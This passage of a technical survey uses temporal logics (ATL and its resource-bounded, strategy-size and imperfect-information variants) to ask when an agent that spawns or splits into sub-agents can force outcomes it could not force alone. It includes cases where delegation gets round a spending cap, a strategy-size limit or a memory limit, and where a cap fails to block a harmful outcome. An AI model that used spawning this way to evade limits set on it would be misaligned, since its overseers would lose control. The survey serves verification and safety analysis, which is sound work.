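The split is harder if i′ must keep a useful power of its own. Suppose that in one step i can either unlock or sound an alarm, but not both. We want the key alone to be able to force the unlocking, and i′ alone to be able to force the alarm. No split does this, because by superadditivity the two sub-agents could then force both events in the same step, which i could not. At best, we can give one of them priority, for instance by letting i′ sound the alarm only when the key is not in use. For the same reason, we cannot split a single presser into one sub-agent that can always press left and another that can always press right.

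### Deciding whether a suitable split exists

For goals about the next state, Guelev's algorithm treats the sub-agents as players in a small game whose outcomes are i's actions. In the alarm example, "the key can force the unlocking" becomes "the key can force the outcome to be one of i's actions that guarantee the unlocking, whatever everyone else does". If a coalition also contains outside agents, the algorithm considers each of their possible joint actions. It then looks for a game that satisfies all the translated conditions, in which every play results in exactly one action of i and all the sub-agents together can force any of i's actions. This is a satisfiability problem for Coalition Logic, which logicians already knew how to solve.

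Guelev proves that model checking is decidable, meaning that an algorithm always gives the right answer, for formulas in which the new operators come in blocks:

⟨i₁ ⊑ Γ₁⟩ … ⟨iₘ ⊑ Γₘ⟩φ

Several agents can split at once, but φ must contain no further splits. This excludes "however i splits, j can split so that φ holds". It also excludes "i can split so that k can eventually reach a state where j can split", so the result does not cover a system in which agents keep dividing as they work.

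When φ concerns more than one step, a single mapping has to work in all states. The algorithm then tries assignments that fix the states in which each part of the formula is true. It also has to rewrite every "until" as a chain of "next" steps, whose length depends on the number of states. The number of assignments is so large that Guelev claims only decidability in principle. The algorithm isn't needed to find what all the sub-agents can force together, because the identity already determines that.

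*Agents and Roles* (Ryan and Schobbens, 2001) compared ATL models with different sets of agents before Guelev did. Its approach suggests a more general operator that replaces a whole coalition rather than a single agent. Ryan and Schobbens did not add such an operator to the language, but Guelev notes that the algorithm extends to it.

### Giving variables away

Guelev's operator removes the original agent, but most delegators continue to act alongside their sub-agents. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2010) studies a setting where the agent giving up powers remains. In the paper's logic, an agent's powers are the true-or-false variables it owns. Each variable has exactly one owner, and only the owner can change its value. A basic program transfers one variable from its owner to another agent without changing its value. Longer programs combine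 these transfers using sequences, choices, tests and repetition. In one such program, agent i gives its variables to agent j one at a time until j can achieve φ.

The logic has an ability operator, ◇_C φ, which is true if the agents in C can make φ true by changing their own variables while all other variables keep their current values. This is weaker than forcing. In one of the paper's examples, agent 1 owns p and q, which are both true, and agent 2 owns r, which is false. If agent 1 gives either p or q to agent 2, then agent 2 can make "(p or q) and r" true. But agent 2 already had this ability in the ◇ sense before the transfer, because p and q were true and it only had to set r to true. It could not force the result, because agent 1 might set both p and q to false. After the transfer, agent 2 can force it by setting r and the variable it received to true. The ◇ formula is true both before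 and after the transfer, so it does not capture this gain in power.

Giving variables away does not let agent 1 achieve anything new, at least for goals that concern only the values of variables. The transfer shrinks the set of variables the agent controls and changes no values. Any combination of values the agent can bring about with the smaller set, it could also have brought about with the larger one by leaving the extra variables alone. The agent also gains no ability to force an outcome. If some choice of values for its remaining variables makes φ true whatever happens to all the others, the same choice would have worked before the transfer.

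For such goals, van der Hoek and colleagues also show that the members of a coalition C can make φ true by cooperating if and only if they can give variables to one chosen member who can then make φ true alone. The same variables are available in both cases, so a transfer between two members of a coalition never changes what the coalition as a whole can achieve.

Pooling powers in one agent works as well as cooperation only if that agent can exercise any number of them at the same time. This result assumes it can, but the door is a case where it can't. Let the variable ℓ mean that someone is pressing the left button and r that someone is pressing the right one. In the logic of transfer, an agent that owns both variables can set them to true in the same step and open the door. At the real door, a single agent may use either button but cannot reach both at once, so it still needs a second agent.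 The assumption may hold for switches in a configuration file, but not for tasks that each occupy an agent for a while.

### Control over who controls what

The giver does gain something if its goal concerns who owns a variable. Van der Hoek and colleagues distinguish first-order control, the power to choose the values of variables, from second-order control, the power to decide who can choose them. If i owns p, i can make "j owns p" true by giving p to j, or leave it false by keeping p. Neither i alone nor i and j together can do this by setting variables.

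They define a combined notion of control, under which i controls φ if it can make φ true by first giving away some variables and then setting the rest, and can also make φ false this way. The order of the two steps matters. Suppose agent 1 owns p, which is currently true, and wants agent 3 to own p while p is false. If agent 1 gives p away first, it can no longer set p to false. If it sets p to false first and then gives it away, it reaches the goal, but agent 3 can make p true again at any time.

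Transfers can also change ownership while preserving guarantees. In another example from the paper, a server and two clients share the variables p₁ and p₂. The server owns one variable, and the client whose number matches the other variable owns that one. The server repeatedly hands its variable to the client with the matching number, while the other client hands its variable to the server. After each exchange, the server can still ensure that p₁ and p₂ are not both true by setting its variable to false, and the clients can still ensure that at least one is true by setting theirs to true. Both guarantees count as forcing because neither depends on the values the other side chooses.

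All of this assumes that whoever can set a variable can also pass it on. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that people often let someone decide for them without letting that person hand the decision to a third party. They sketch a variant of the logic with two lists, one for who can set each variable and one for who can transfer it. A transfer changes only the first list, but it can increase the power of the agent that orders it. If i has the right to transfer p while j can set it, i can reassign p to itself. Here i is like a delegator that can at any time take back a permission it lent to a sub-agent.

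Model checking for the basic logic is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. So is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any model makes a formula true. Both problems were already PSPACE-complete without transfers, so adding transfers makes neither harder. PSPACE-complete problems are believed to be harder than ATL model checking on a full transition table, but the inputs here are much shorter, because a list of k variables and their owners stands for 2ᵏ combinations of values.

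The result is correct, but the original proof was flawed. *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (Balbiani, Herzig and colleagues, 2014) points out that the 2010 algorithm guesses its way through a program and sometimes negates the answer. Negation turns a claim about some guess into a claim about every guess, and an algorithm that mixes the two can solve harder problems than one that only guesses. The original argument therefore established only that exponential time is enough. The 2014 paper proves the stronger claim by translating the logic into a related one and using divide and conquer. To test whether N repetitions of a program can lead from one situation to another, its algorithm looks for a situation halfway between them and tests each half separately. It reuses the same memory for both halves, so it needs little memory even when N is exponentially large.

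### The same question for a single decision

Agent foundations, which studies the mathematics of agents, has its own account of sub-agents. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a single decision as a table. Each row is an act the agent can choose, each column is a possible state of the environment, and each entry is the resulting world. The environment includes other agents and their acts. In earlier slides with the same title, Garrabrant (2020) defines an agent as able to ensure a set S of worlds if every entry in some row is in S.

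This is the same as forcing in one step. For example, agent 1's table for the two-agent door shows its veto as the row "idle", which contains only "closed".

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two special kinds of subagent:

- An *additive* subagent has the same columns but only some of the rows. It represents an agent that has made a commitment. In their example, a driver can choose between a seaside road, a highway and a country road. If she commits to avoiding the country road, she becomes an additive subagent of her earlier self.
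- A *multiplicative* subagent makes only part of the choice. The original agent's acts are pairs (x, y), and the subagent chooses x while y becomes part of its environment. A player in a team is a multiplicative subagent of the team.

P and B at the door are of the multiplicative kind. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a general method for producing such pairs. It sorts an agent's acts into groups, lets one player choose the group, and lets the other choose a plan that selects one act from every group. If we sort the presser's acts into {left, right} and {idle}, P chooses the group and B chooses the plan. In one of their equivalent definitions, the choices of a player and the rest of the team must together be able to produce every act of the team. This is the same condition as the surjectivity of Guelev's h.

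They prove that every subagent is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent. In other words, one can always reach it by first deleting acts and then sharing out the choice between the remaining ones. Their paper has no theorems about what subagents can ensure, but these follow quickly from the definitions, as long as nobody's set of options is empty:

- Each row of an additive subagent's table is also a row of the original agent's table. So the original agent can ensure everything that the subagent can.
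- If a multiplicative subagent can ensure S by choosing x, the result lies in S for every y and every state of the environment. The original agent can then ensure S by choosing x together with any y.

Together with the decomposition theorem, this means that no subagent of either kind, or any mixture of them, can ensure more than the agent it came from. A subagent may be able to ensure much less. For example, B cannot even ensure that the two-agent door stays closed.

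These results concern one subagent at a time, while Guelev's identity concerns all of them together. For a team whose members make multiplicative choices, the corresponding result follows directly from the definition. Apart from duplicate rows and columns, the table for the pairs (x, y) is the original agent's table, so the team can ensure exactly what the original agent could. Guelev proves this for strategies that extend over time and for coalitions with outsiders, which a table for a single decision cannot represent. However, Cartesian frames also cover commitments, which Guelev's definition excludes because a commitment that removes one of i's actions would make h miss that action.

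The framework also contains operations that enlarge what an agent can ensure. *Internalizing* moves part of the environment into the agent. If we internalize agent 2's choice of button in agent 1's table, the rows become pairs of presses, and the row where agent 1 presses left and agent 2 presses right contains only "open". *Assuming* deletes columns. If we assume that agent 2 always presses right, agent 1 can ensure that the door opens by pressing left. Internalizing matches counting a spawned sub-agent as a member of the coalition, and assuming matches fixing its program, which were the two ways of modelling the sub-agent that let the delegator open the door.

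## What does dividing a fixed budget among sub-agents do?

In the models so far, actions use no resources. A real delegator's actions use money, energy or computing time, and running sub-agents uses more. If a system splits a fixed budget among its sub-agents, together they can force no more than they could by drawing on a common pool, and sometimes less. Sub-agents may still be worth the resources they use if they bring new actions or ones that need less of the budget. The answer also changes if every new agent arrives with its own budget, as often happens with limits on memory.

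### Putting a price on actions

*Resource-bounded alternating-time temporal logic* (2010) extends ATL with costs for actions, so that a coalition must reach its goal within a stated endowment. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2018) generalises this logic to RB±ATL, where each action has a cost in every resource, which is positive if the action consumes the resource and negative if it produces some. The cost can depend on the state and on who acts. The cost of a joint action is the sum of the members' costs.

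Formulas contain ⟨⟨Aᵇ⟩⟩ in place of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where the endowment b has one number for each resource. The goals are those of ATL, and the truth condition has one extra requirement:

⟨⟨Aᵇ⟩⟩ψ is true at a state q if and only if the agents in A have a joint strategy F such that, in every run in out(q, F), ψ holds and the total cost of A's actions so far is at most b at every step.

The endowment therefore limits only the coalition's total resource use, and one member may use all of it. Actions by agents outside A do not count against it, so the coalition has to succeed even against opponents with unlimited resources. If b is infinite, the formula means the same as in ordinary ATL.

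Every agent can idle in any state without using resources. A coalition that has reached its goal can therefore stop using resources, and adding members to a coalition without changing its budget never reduces what it can force, because the new members can idle.

### The door with prices

Suppose that at the two-button door each press uses 1 unit of the budget, the spawn action that starts the sub-agent uses 1, and idling uses none. As before, d is the delegator and s is the dormant sub-agent.

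| Endowment | Can d open the door in the baseline? | Can d and s open it, with spawning? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | no, because spawning leaves 1 unit and the two presses cost 2 |
| 3 | no | yes |
| unlimited | no | yes |

So ⟨⟨{d,s}³⟩⟩ eventually open is true in the starting state, and ⟨⟨{d,s}²⟩⟩ eventually open is false. In the baseline, no amount of money helps, because d can press only one button per step.

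We can confirm that the gain comes from the second simultaneous press by changing the door so that a pressed button stays down. Now d can open it alone with 2 units by pressing left and then right. With 1 unit, the door stays closed whether or not d spawns s. The sub-agent no longer adds power at any budget, although d can still divide its budget with s as before.

Dividing the money can even make the plan fail. At the original door, suppose d and s have fixed shares of the 3 units and cannot pay for each other. The plan works if d gets 2 units, one for spawning and one for its press, and s gets 1. If d gets all 3, s cannot pay for its press. If d gets only 1, it has nothing left for its own press after spawning.

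If a coalition can force a goal with fixed shares, it can also force it with a pool of the same total size, because its members can use the same strategies and stay within the total by staying within their shares. The converse is false, because a coalition can sometimes force a goal with a pool but not with any division of that pool into fixed shares. Suppose d and s each look after a machine, an outsider breaks one of the two, and only the agent at the broken machine can repair it, which takes 2 units. A pool of 2 units is enough, but with fixed shares each agent needs 2 units in case its own machine breaks, so the coalition needs 4.

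### Sub-agents that save money

The previous section showed that an agent gains no power by splitting its own actions among sub-agents. This still holds under a budget if every joint action of the sub-agents uses at least as much of the budget as the original agent's corresponding action. The original agent could then copy the sub-agents' strategy step by step without using more of the budget than they do.

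Sub-agents can add power if they need fewer resources than the delegator to do the same task. Suppose a task takes the delegator 5 units, but a sub-agent can do it with 1 unit and takes 1 unit to spawn. With an endowment of 2, the delegator can get the task done only by delegating. This gain disappears once the delegator has 5 units. An analyst can therefore distinguish this case from the door example by repeating the baseline check with an infinite endowment. If the delegator can then force the goal alone, the sub-agent only saved resources. If it still can't, the sub-agent supplied an action that no amount of resources could replace.

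Knowing which endowments are sufficient would be more informative than testing one at a time. *Parameterised Resource-Bounded ATL*, by Alechina, Demri and Logan, gives an algorithm for finding them. For the original door, the smallest sufficient endowment is 3 units with spawning, and no endowment is sufficient without it. If the open door were a harmful outcome, the highest safe spending cap would be 2 units.

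When goals are nested, this kind of cap doesn't limit the total the agents use, because each ⟨⟨Aᵇ⟩⟩ gives them a fresh budget. For example, ⟨⟨{d,s}²⟩⟩ next ⟨⟨{d,s}²⟩⟩ next open is true in the starting state. The outer budget covers spawning and the inner one covers both presses, so the agents use 3 units in total, although each bound in the formula is 2. Resource agent logic (RAL), a related logic by Bulling and Farwer, also has operators under which the agents must continue with whatever they have left.

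### Actions that earn resources

If s can also work once active, producing 1 unit each time, the coalition needs an endowment of only 1. The delegator uses that unit to spawn s, s works twice, and the presses use the two units it produces. With an endowment of 0, the plan fails even though s would soon replace the unit used to spawn it. Alechina and colleagues require the coalition to stay within its endowment at every step, so it can't use units before s produces them.

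Their example has two resources. Agent 1 needs 5 units of the first resource for a final action, and it can turn 1 unit of the second into 2 units of the first. Alone, it has to start with 3 units of the first resource and 1 of the second. Agent 2 can turn 1 unit of the first back into 1 unit of the second. If the agents alternate, each round trip adds 1 unit of the first resource and leaves the amount of the second unchanged. They can therefore start with only 1 unit of the second resource. After three round trips they have 3 units of the first, and agent 1's next conversion brings this to 5.

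Production makes model checking much harder, because an agent can go round a profitable loop any number of times, so the possible amounts have no upper limit. The algorithm of Alechina and colleagues searches forward from the starting state and keeps track of what the coalition has left. For a goal like "eventually open", it deals with loops as follows:

1. If the search returns to an earlier state on its path with no more of any resource than before, it abandons that branch, since the loop achieved nothing.
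2. If it returns with more of some resource and no less of any other, it sets the amount of the increased resource to infinity, since the coalition could repeat the loop until it had enough.

They prove that this search always ends, so model checking for RB±ATL is decidable. They also prove that it is EXPSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The proof translates a question about Petri nets, a standard model of processes that consume and produce tokens, into a model with a single agent, so the difficulty comes from the resources and would remain without any sub-agents. *On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics*, by Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, gives the exact complexity, 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed can grow doubly exponentially. With only one resource, polynomial memory is enough.

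For RAL with unbounded production and consumption, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. In *The virtues of idleness*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues identify a free idle action, meaning one that consumes no resources, as one of the features that affect decidability. With free idling, an algorithm only has to find a plan that reaches the goal within the agents' resources, because the agents can idle forever afterwards. Without it, the agents must also have enough resources to keep acting forever.

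### Budgets of time and shared pools

Model checking becomes easier if some resource steadily runs out. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (Alechina and Logan, 2018) studies models in which every action uses at least 1 unit of a resource that no action can produce, such as time or the charge of a battery that can't be recharged. Every run then ends after a bounded number of steps. Polynomial memory is enough to check a formula if the endowments are in unary notation, where the number 5 takes up five symbols. RAL also becomes decidable with such a resource.

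In these models each agent has its own endowment, and even waiting uses some of it. When the resource is time, separate endowments act as a deadline, while a shared pool limits total working hours. Suppose a system has two jobs that take three steps each. If every agent has 3 units of time, two agents can finish both jobs but one cannot. With a shared pool of 6 units, one agent can also finish both, by doing them one after the other. Delegation therefore helps under a deadline, because agents can work at the same time and each additional agent brings its own 3 units.

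An additional agent can also limit a coalition, because a run ends as soon as any member lacks the resources for its next action. If a delegator with 5 units of time includes a sub-agent with 1 unit in its coalition, their plan can last only one step. A modeller who wants a sub-agent to stay dormant until the delegator needs it must give it enough time to cover the wait.

Agents may also have to compete with outsiders for resources, for example when they all use the same computers. Della Monica, Napoli and Parente (2013) model this in *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios*. Each agent has its own money to buy resources from a shared pool, at prices that can rise as the pool shrinks. Agents can produce resources only up to a fixed limit. Model checking is EXPTIME-complete, so it can take exponential time. Sub-agents in this model can affect their opponents by using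 up the pool. The endowments of RB±ATL do not capture this effect, because outsiders there always have enough resources.

Many practical limits cap the rate of spending, not the total. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) adds such limits to ATL by requiring a single coalition strategy to reach a goal and keep long-run averages within given thresholds. A cap on the average restricts only plans that keep spending, so it would not protect the door. The agents can spend their 3 units and then idle forever, and their average spending per step tends to zero.

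### A limit on the size of a plan

A strategy in ATL may be a table with millions of entries, which no real agent could store or follow. *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2017) therefore proposes counting only strategies that can be written as a short list of rules. Each rule has a condition and an action, and the agent takes the action of the first rule whose condition holds. The last condition is always true, so some rule applies in every state. The size of a strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions, not counting brackets.

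In their example of a ticket machine, a customer can follow this list:

1. If you have paid, idle.
2. If you have a ticket, idle.
3. If there is an error, idle.
4. If you have selected a ticket, pay.
5. Otherwise, select a ticket.

Each condition is a single symbol, so the strategy has size 5, and no smaller one guarantees a ticket. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤ᵏψ is true if coalition A has a joint strategy of size at most k that forces ψ. The opponents may still behave in any way, however complicated.

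The limit k applies to the whole coalition. In the longer article *Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano by default define the size of a joint strategy as the sum of the sizes of its members' strategies. They also mention measures that are not sums, such as the size of the largest condition that any member uses. Aruta, Malvone and Murano (2024) also use the sum in *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability*, which presents the first tool for this logic. However, their printed pseudocode compares each condition with k separately and never adds up the sizes. Anyone who relies on the total should first test the tool on a small example.

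Suppose that at each step, an outsider sends a service a request of kind 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each kind needs a different reply, and a wrong or missing reply crashes the service permanently. A single agent can keep the service running with four rules: "if kind 1, reply 1", "if kind 2, reply 2", "if kind 3, reply 3" and "otherwise, reply 4". This strategy has size 4, which is the smallest possible because four different replies need four rules.

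Two sub-agents now replace the single agent. One can send only replies 1 and 2, the other can send only replies 3 and 4, and if both reply at once, their replies cancel out. Each sub-agent needs two rules for its own requests and a third rule for idling otherwise, so each strategy has size 3 and the total is 6.

| Size limit | One agent | Two sub-agents, limit for each | Two sub-agents, limit on the total |
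|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 or 5 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes |

The pair can carry out a plan that is too large for one agent if each member has its own limit of 3. If the limit applies to their total instead, splitting the plan only makes it longer, because each sub-agent needs a rule for when to do nothing. Even a member that always idles needs one rule, which adds 1 to the total. A larger coalition can therefore be weaker than a smaller one under the same total limit. An analyst who includes every sub-agent in the check should raise k by 1 for each sub-agent that might have nothing to do.

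A limit on total size still allows some gains, though. Suppose each request calls for a reply in one of three languages and one of three formats. A single agent has to choose among nine replies, so it needs at least nine rules, and its strategy has size at least 9. If one sub-agent chooses the language and another the format, each needs only three rules, and the total size is 6. The single agent needs more rules because each one has to specify a complete reply. If it could follow one list of rules for language and another for format at the same time, it would not need the split.

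### Limits on memory

*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, by Vester (2013), limits each member's memory separately. A member's strategy is a machine with k memory states. At each step, the machine chooses an action based on its current memory state and what the member sees, then updates its memory.

Suppose a bell has to ring for the first time in the third step, and an agent can see only whether it has rung yet. This goal involves counting steps, so it belongs to ATL\*. A single agent with two memory states cannot achieve it. The agent has to wait in the first two steps. If its memory is the same in both steps, it will wait forever. If its memory changes between them, it waits in both memory states, so it will wait in the third step too.

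Two sub-agents could replace this agent, with the bell ringing only when both press. One presses in every odd-numbered step, and the other presses in every step after step 1. They first press together in step 3, and each needs only two memory states. By Guelev's identity from the previous section, this split would add no power if memory were unlimited. It does add power when the memory limit applies to each agent separately, because n agents with k states each have up to kⁿ combinations of states, which is four in this example. If the limit applied to the total number of states instead, the split would have no advantage here, because the pair uses four states, two each, and a single agent needs only three.

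The same system can face both kinds of limit. A language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, limits each running copy separately, while the copies may all draw on one account to pay for their computing. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) limits both strategy size and resource use. The sizes of a coalition's strategies must add up to at most k, and each agent has its own supply of a resource, such as battery charge, that it cannot refill. If k and the resource limit are fixed, model checking takes polynomial time.

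With the limits fixed, a program can try every small enough strategy and check the runs each one allows. But the number of strategies grows exponentially with k, and the program also has to consider every way of dividing k among the members. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) avoids this exhaustive search by having a language model propose strategies and a model checker verify them. On the paper's benchmark, this gave the right outcome in 92% of cases and handled coalitions of up to 11 agents and limits up to k = 100. A verified strategy proves that a coalition can force the goal, but a strategy may exist even when the language model finds none, so this method cannot establish that a group of sub-agents is unable to force a harmful outcome.

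## How does what each sub-agent can see change the answer?

So far, every agent has seen the whole state at every step. Sub-agents built from language models rarely do. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes systems in which a supervisor hands out subtasks. Each sub-agent sees information specific to its task, can take in only a limited amount of text, and produces intermediate results that do not automatically reach the others. A group of sub-agents can therefore be weaker than the single agent it replaces. But delegation can add power if a sub-agent sees something that the delegator cannot.

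### Uniform strategies

To model limited sight, we give each agent a a relation ∼ₐ between states, where q ∼ₐ q′ means that a cannot tell q from q′. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, use these definitions:

- If a cannot tell two states apart, it has the same actions in both. Otherwise it could tell them apart by checking what it can do.
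- Two histories are indistinguishable for a if they have the same length and a cannot tell apart the states at any position.
- A strategy for a is *uniform* if it prescribes the same action after any two histories that are indistinguishable for a.

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is now true at q if the members of A have a joint strategy F, uniform for each member, such that every run in out(q, F) satisfies ψ. These agents have perfect recall, meaning they remember everything they have seen. Memory can now affect what a coalition can force in ATL, unlike under perfect information, because an agent may need to remember something it no longer sees.

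The coalition has to use uniform strategies, but agents outside it are unrestricted, as *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) points out. Limiting what an opponent can see in the model therefore doesn't change what the coalition can force, because the coalition's strategy must still succeed against anything the opponent could do, including guessing correctly.

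### A door with a hidden bit

Suppose a new door has two buttons that an agent with two hands can press at once. In the first step, the buttons do nothing, and an outsider sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1. After that, the door stays closed until someone presses a button. It then opens if the presses match the bit, and otherwise it locks permanently.

| Bit | Hand 1 must press | Hand 2 must press |
|---|---|---|
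| 0 | left | right |
| 1 | right | left |

An agent that controls both hands and sees the bit can force the door open by pressing the matching buttons in the second step.

Now two sub-agents replace this agent. The scout controls hand 1 and sees the bit. The helper controls hand 2 and sees only whether the door is closed, open or locked. They cannot force the door open, even though together they have exactly the original agent's actions. Under perfect information, Guelev's identity would guarantee that they could force the same outcomes as the original agent.

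Until someone presses a button, the helper sees a closed door whatever the bit is, so it learns nothing by waiting. Its strategy therefore fixes in advance when it will first press and which button. The door locks if the helper presses left when the bit is 0 or right when the bit is 1. It also locks if the scout presses first.

Now suppose the scout can send the helper a message by switching on a lamp that the helper sees. In the second step, the scout switches the lamp on if the bit is 1 and leaves it off if the bit is 0. In the third step, both press the matching buttons. The pair can now force the door open, but one step later than the single agent could. If the door had to open in the second step, the message would come too late.

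The pair would need no message if the door were more lenient. Suppose it locks only if the hands press different buttons in the wrong arrangement, and ignores any other press. The helper can then press left in the second step and right in the third, while the scout joins in only when the helper's press is correct. The door opens even though the helper never learns the bit. Running the check is therefore more reliable than using intuition to decide who needs to know what.

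The result depends on the outsider setting the bit after the run has begun. Suppose instead that the bit is already 0 at the start. The joint strategy "scout presses left, helper presses right" is uniform and opens the strict door from this state, so the formula is true, even though the helper cannot know to follow it. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, call this the objective reading of ability, in which a designer asks whether a suitable strategy exists. In the subjective reading, the agents ask, so the strategy must also work from the other states they consider possible. If the outsider sets the bit during the run, a strategy has to cover both values under either reading.

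### Delegating in order to see

Now suppose the delegator has both hands, but the bit appears on a panel in another room. Alone, the delegator cannot force the door open, because it has to choose between two pairs of presses without knowing which is right. If it can spawn a sub-agent in the other room that can work the lamp, the two can force the door open together, even though the sub-agent never touches a button.

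A check that assumes perfect information would miss this gain, because it would assume the delegator can see the panel and so could already open the door in the baseline. An analyst therefore has to record what the delegator can see in the baseline.

When a delegator splits up its own actions, the proof of Guelev's identity shows which views matter:

- The sub-agents gain no power if the original agent sees everything that any of them sees. It can then work out what each of them would do and take the corresponding action itself.
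- The sub-agents lose no power if each of them sees everything that the original agent saw. Each can then work out which action the original agent would have taken and do its own part.

The scout and the helper meet the condition for no gain, but they fail the condition for no loss because the helper cannot see the bit.

### A single agent in disguise

If the scout and the helper immediately shared everything they saw and chose their actions together, they could do exactly what the two-handed agent can do. Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel (2015), in *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions*, make the more general point that a group with full coordination of strategies and knowledge can be viewed as a single agent with the combined abilities and knowledge of all its members. On this view, a team differs from a single agent only if something limits how its members coordinate their actions or share their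 information.

The claim has a formal version. For one coalition, the translation works like this:

1. Replace the coalition with one new agent.
2. Give the new agent the coalition's joint actions as its own actions.
3. Make two states indistinguishable for the new agent exactly when the coalition as a whole cannot tell them apart.

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues report that ATL reduces to its fragment with one-member coalitions if every coalition operates with a single indistinguishability relation. Each coalition can then be replaced by a single new agent. A joint strategy for the coalition is the same as a strategy for that agent, so both can force the same outcomes. The result also covers formulas with several overlapping coalitions, but these need a more careful translation because the same member may belong to more than one coalition.

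The translation shows that a fully coordinated team acts like one agent, but that agent may be more powerful than the delegator was in the baseline. In the door example from the earlier sections, merging the delegator and its active sub-agent produces an agent with nine actions. Two of these press both buttons, and the delegator had neither action in the baseline.

Yoav Goldberg makes a similar distinction for systems built from language models. In *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?* (2024), he argues that many so-called multi-agent systems are modular single agents. In his view, a system is multi-agent when at least some of its agents have a private state that other agents cannot observe, and that state persists between calls and affects their behaviour. Using different prompts, tools or underlying models does not make a system multi-agent, and neither does running its parts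 in parallel.

One of Goldberg's examples is a coding agent that asks a search agent for documentation. If the search agent remembers earlier searches, it can answer a request such as "find more of the same", and the system counts as multi-agent. Otherwise, the coding agent is only calling a function. Similarly, a verifier that checks each version of some code is just a tool unless it remembers its earlier comments, in which case it is a separate agent.

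Both accounts treat private information as important, but they can classify the same system differently. Suppose the verifier has a long private memory, but the coder can get everything in it before every action. The memory then does not limit what they can force together, so in ATL they may still be equivalent to a single agent. Now suppose the delegator starts the helper for one job only, before the outsider sets the bit, and cannot contact it afterwards. By Goldberg's test the helper is just a function call, because it keeps no state between calls, but the group is still weaker than a single agent that chooses both members' actions. What a group can force depends less on whether its members persist than on whether information reaches them before they have to act.

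Goldberg also suggests that sharing the state between modules might produce a single-agent system stronger than the multi-agent one. In ATL, sharing the state can never make the group weaker, because members with more information can still follow every strategy they had before.

### A supervisor that pools what everyone sees

ATL can define a coalition so that its members share what they observe. In *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge*, Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010) imagine that each coalition has a virtual supervisor who receives everything the members observe and tells each of them what to do. A coalition's strategy is therefore a single function from what the members have jointly observed to a joint action. The strategy relies on their distributed knowledge, which is everything that follows from pooling what they know.

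The supervisor gives its members orders but no other information. If it told them more, they could use that information in a different coalition later in the same formula.

In their example, Alice and Bob work at the same company. Each morning someone gives each of them a short or a long task, but never gives both the long one. In the evening, one must shop and the other must collect their child. The supermarket closes early, so whoever has the long task cannot shop.

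Alice and Bob can always manage both errands with a supervisor, but not if each has to follow a separate strategy without exchanging information. Suppose they agree that when both have short tasks, Alice will shop and Bob will collect the child. When Alice has the long task, Bob still sees only his own short task, so he again collects the child and nobody shops. The same problem arises with the roles reversed if they agree that Bob will shop.

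Dima and colleagues prove that model checking is decidable for coalitions with such supervisors. Their algorithm replaces each state q with pairs (q, S), where S is the set of states that the coalition considers possible given everything its members have seen. There are only finitely many pairs, so the algorithm can analyse a finite game between the supervisor and the outsiders. Because a coalition may reach its goal without being able to tell, the algorithm also tracks the states in S for which the goal might not yet have been reached.

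At the strict door, S contains only one state once the scout has seen the bit. The supervisor can immediately order the matching presses, so the scout and the helper can force the door open without the lamp. In effect, this definition gives every coalition a free, instant communication channel.

Some other definitions require every member of a coalition to know that the plan works. An analyst using such a definition might conclude that a delegator became weaker merely because the coalition now included an uninformed sub-agent. Jiang and colleagues discuss a shell game in which one guesser sees where the ball is and picks a shell, while another sees nothing and does nothing. The first guesser can win alone, but under these definitions it loses that ability when it forms a coalition with the second. Jiang and colleagues show that pooling the members' knowledge avoids this problem and preserves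 both monotonicity and superadditivity.

### When each member acts on its own view

Without a supervisor, model checking becomes undecidable. Alur and colleagues announced this result and credited it to unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, but Dima and Ţiplea published the first full proof. The problem is undecidable even with just three agents and the simple formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ always ok, where agent 3 is outside the coalition.

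Dima and Ţiplea's proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers with a finite program and an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts. They turn each machine into a game in which agents 1 and 2 can keep "ok" true forever if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could check the formula could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

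Each run of the game follows one place on the tape, usually a cell or a separator between two cells. Agent 3's early choices determine which place it is. The state then records what happens there as the machine computes, with two steps of the game for each step of the machine. Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the separator on its right, and agent 2 cannot tell a separator from the cell on its right. Since their strategies must be uniform, each has to take the same action in the two places it cannot tell apart.

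This is how the game passes information along the tape. Suppose the machine is reading cell 5, and its program tells it to move right:

1. In the run for cell 5, agent 1 must choose the action that names this instruction. Any other action leads to an error state, where "ok" is false.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell this run from the run for the separator on the right. It therefore names the same instruction there, and the separator's state records it.
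3. In the next step, agent 2 must repeat the instruction at the separator to avoid an error. It cannot tell this run from the run for cell 6, so it repeats the instruction there too, and the state for cell 6 records that the machine has arrived.

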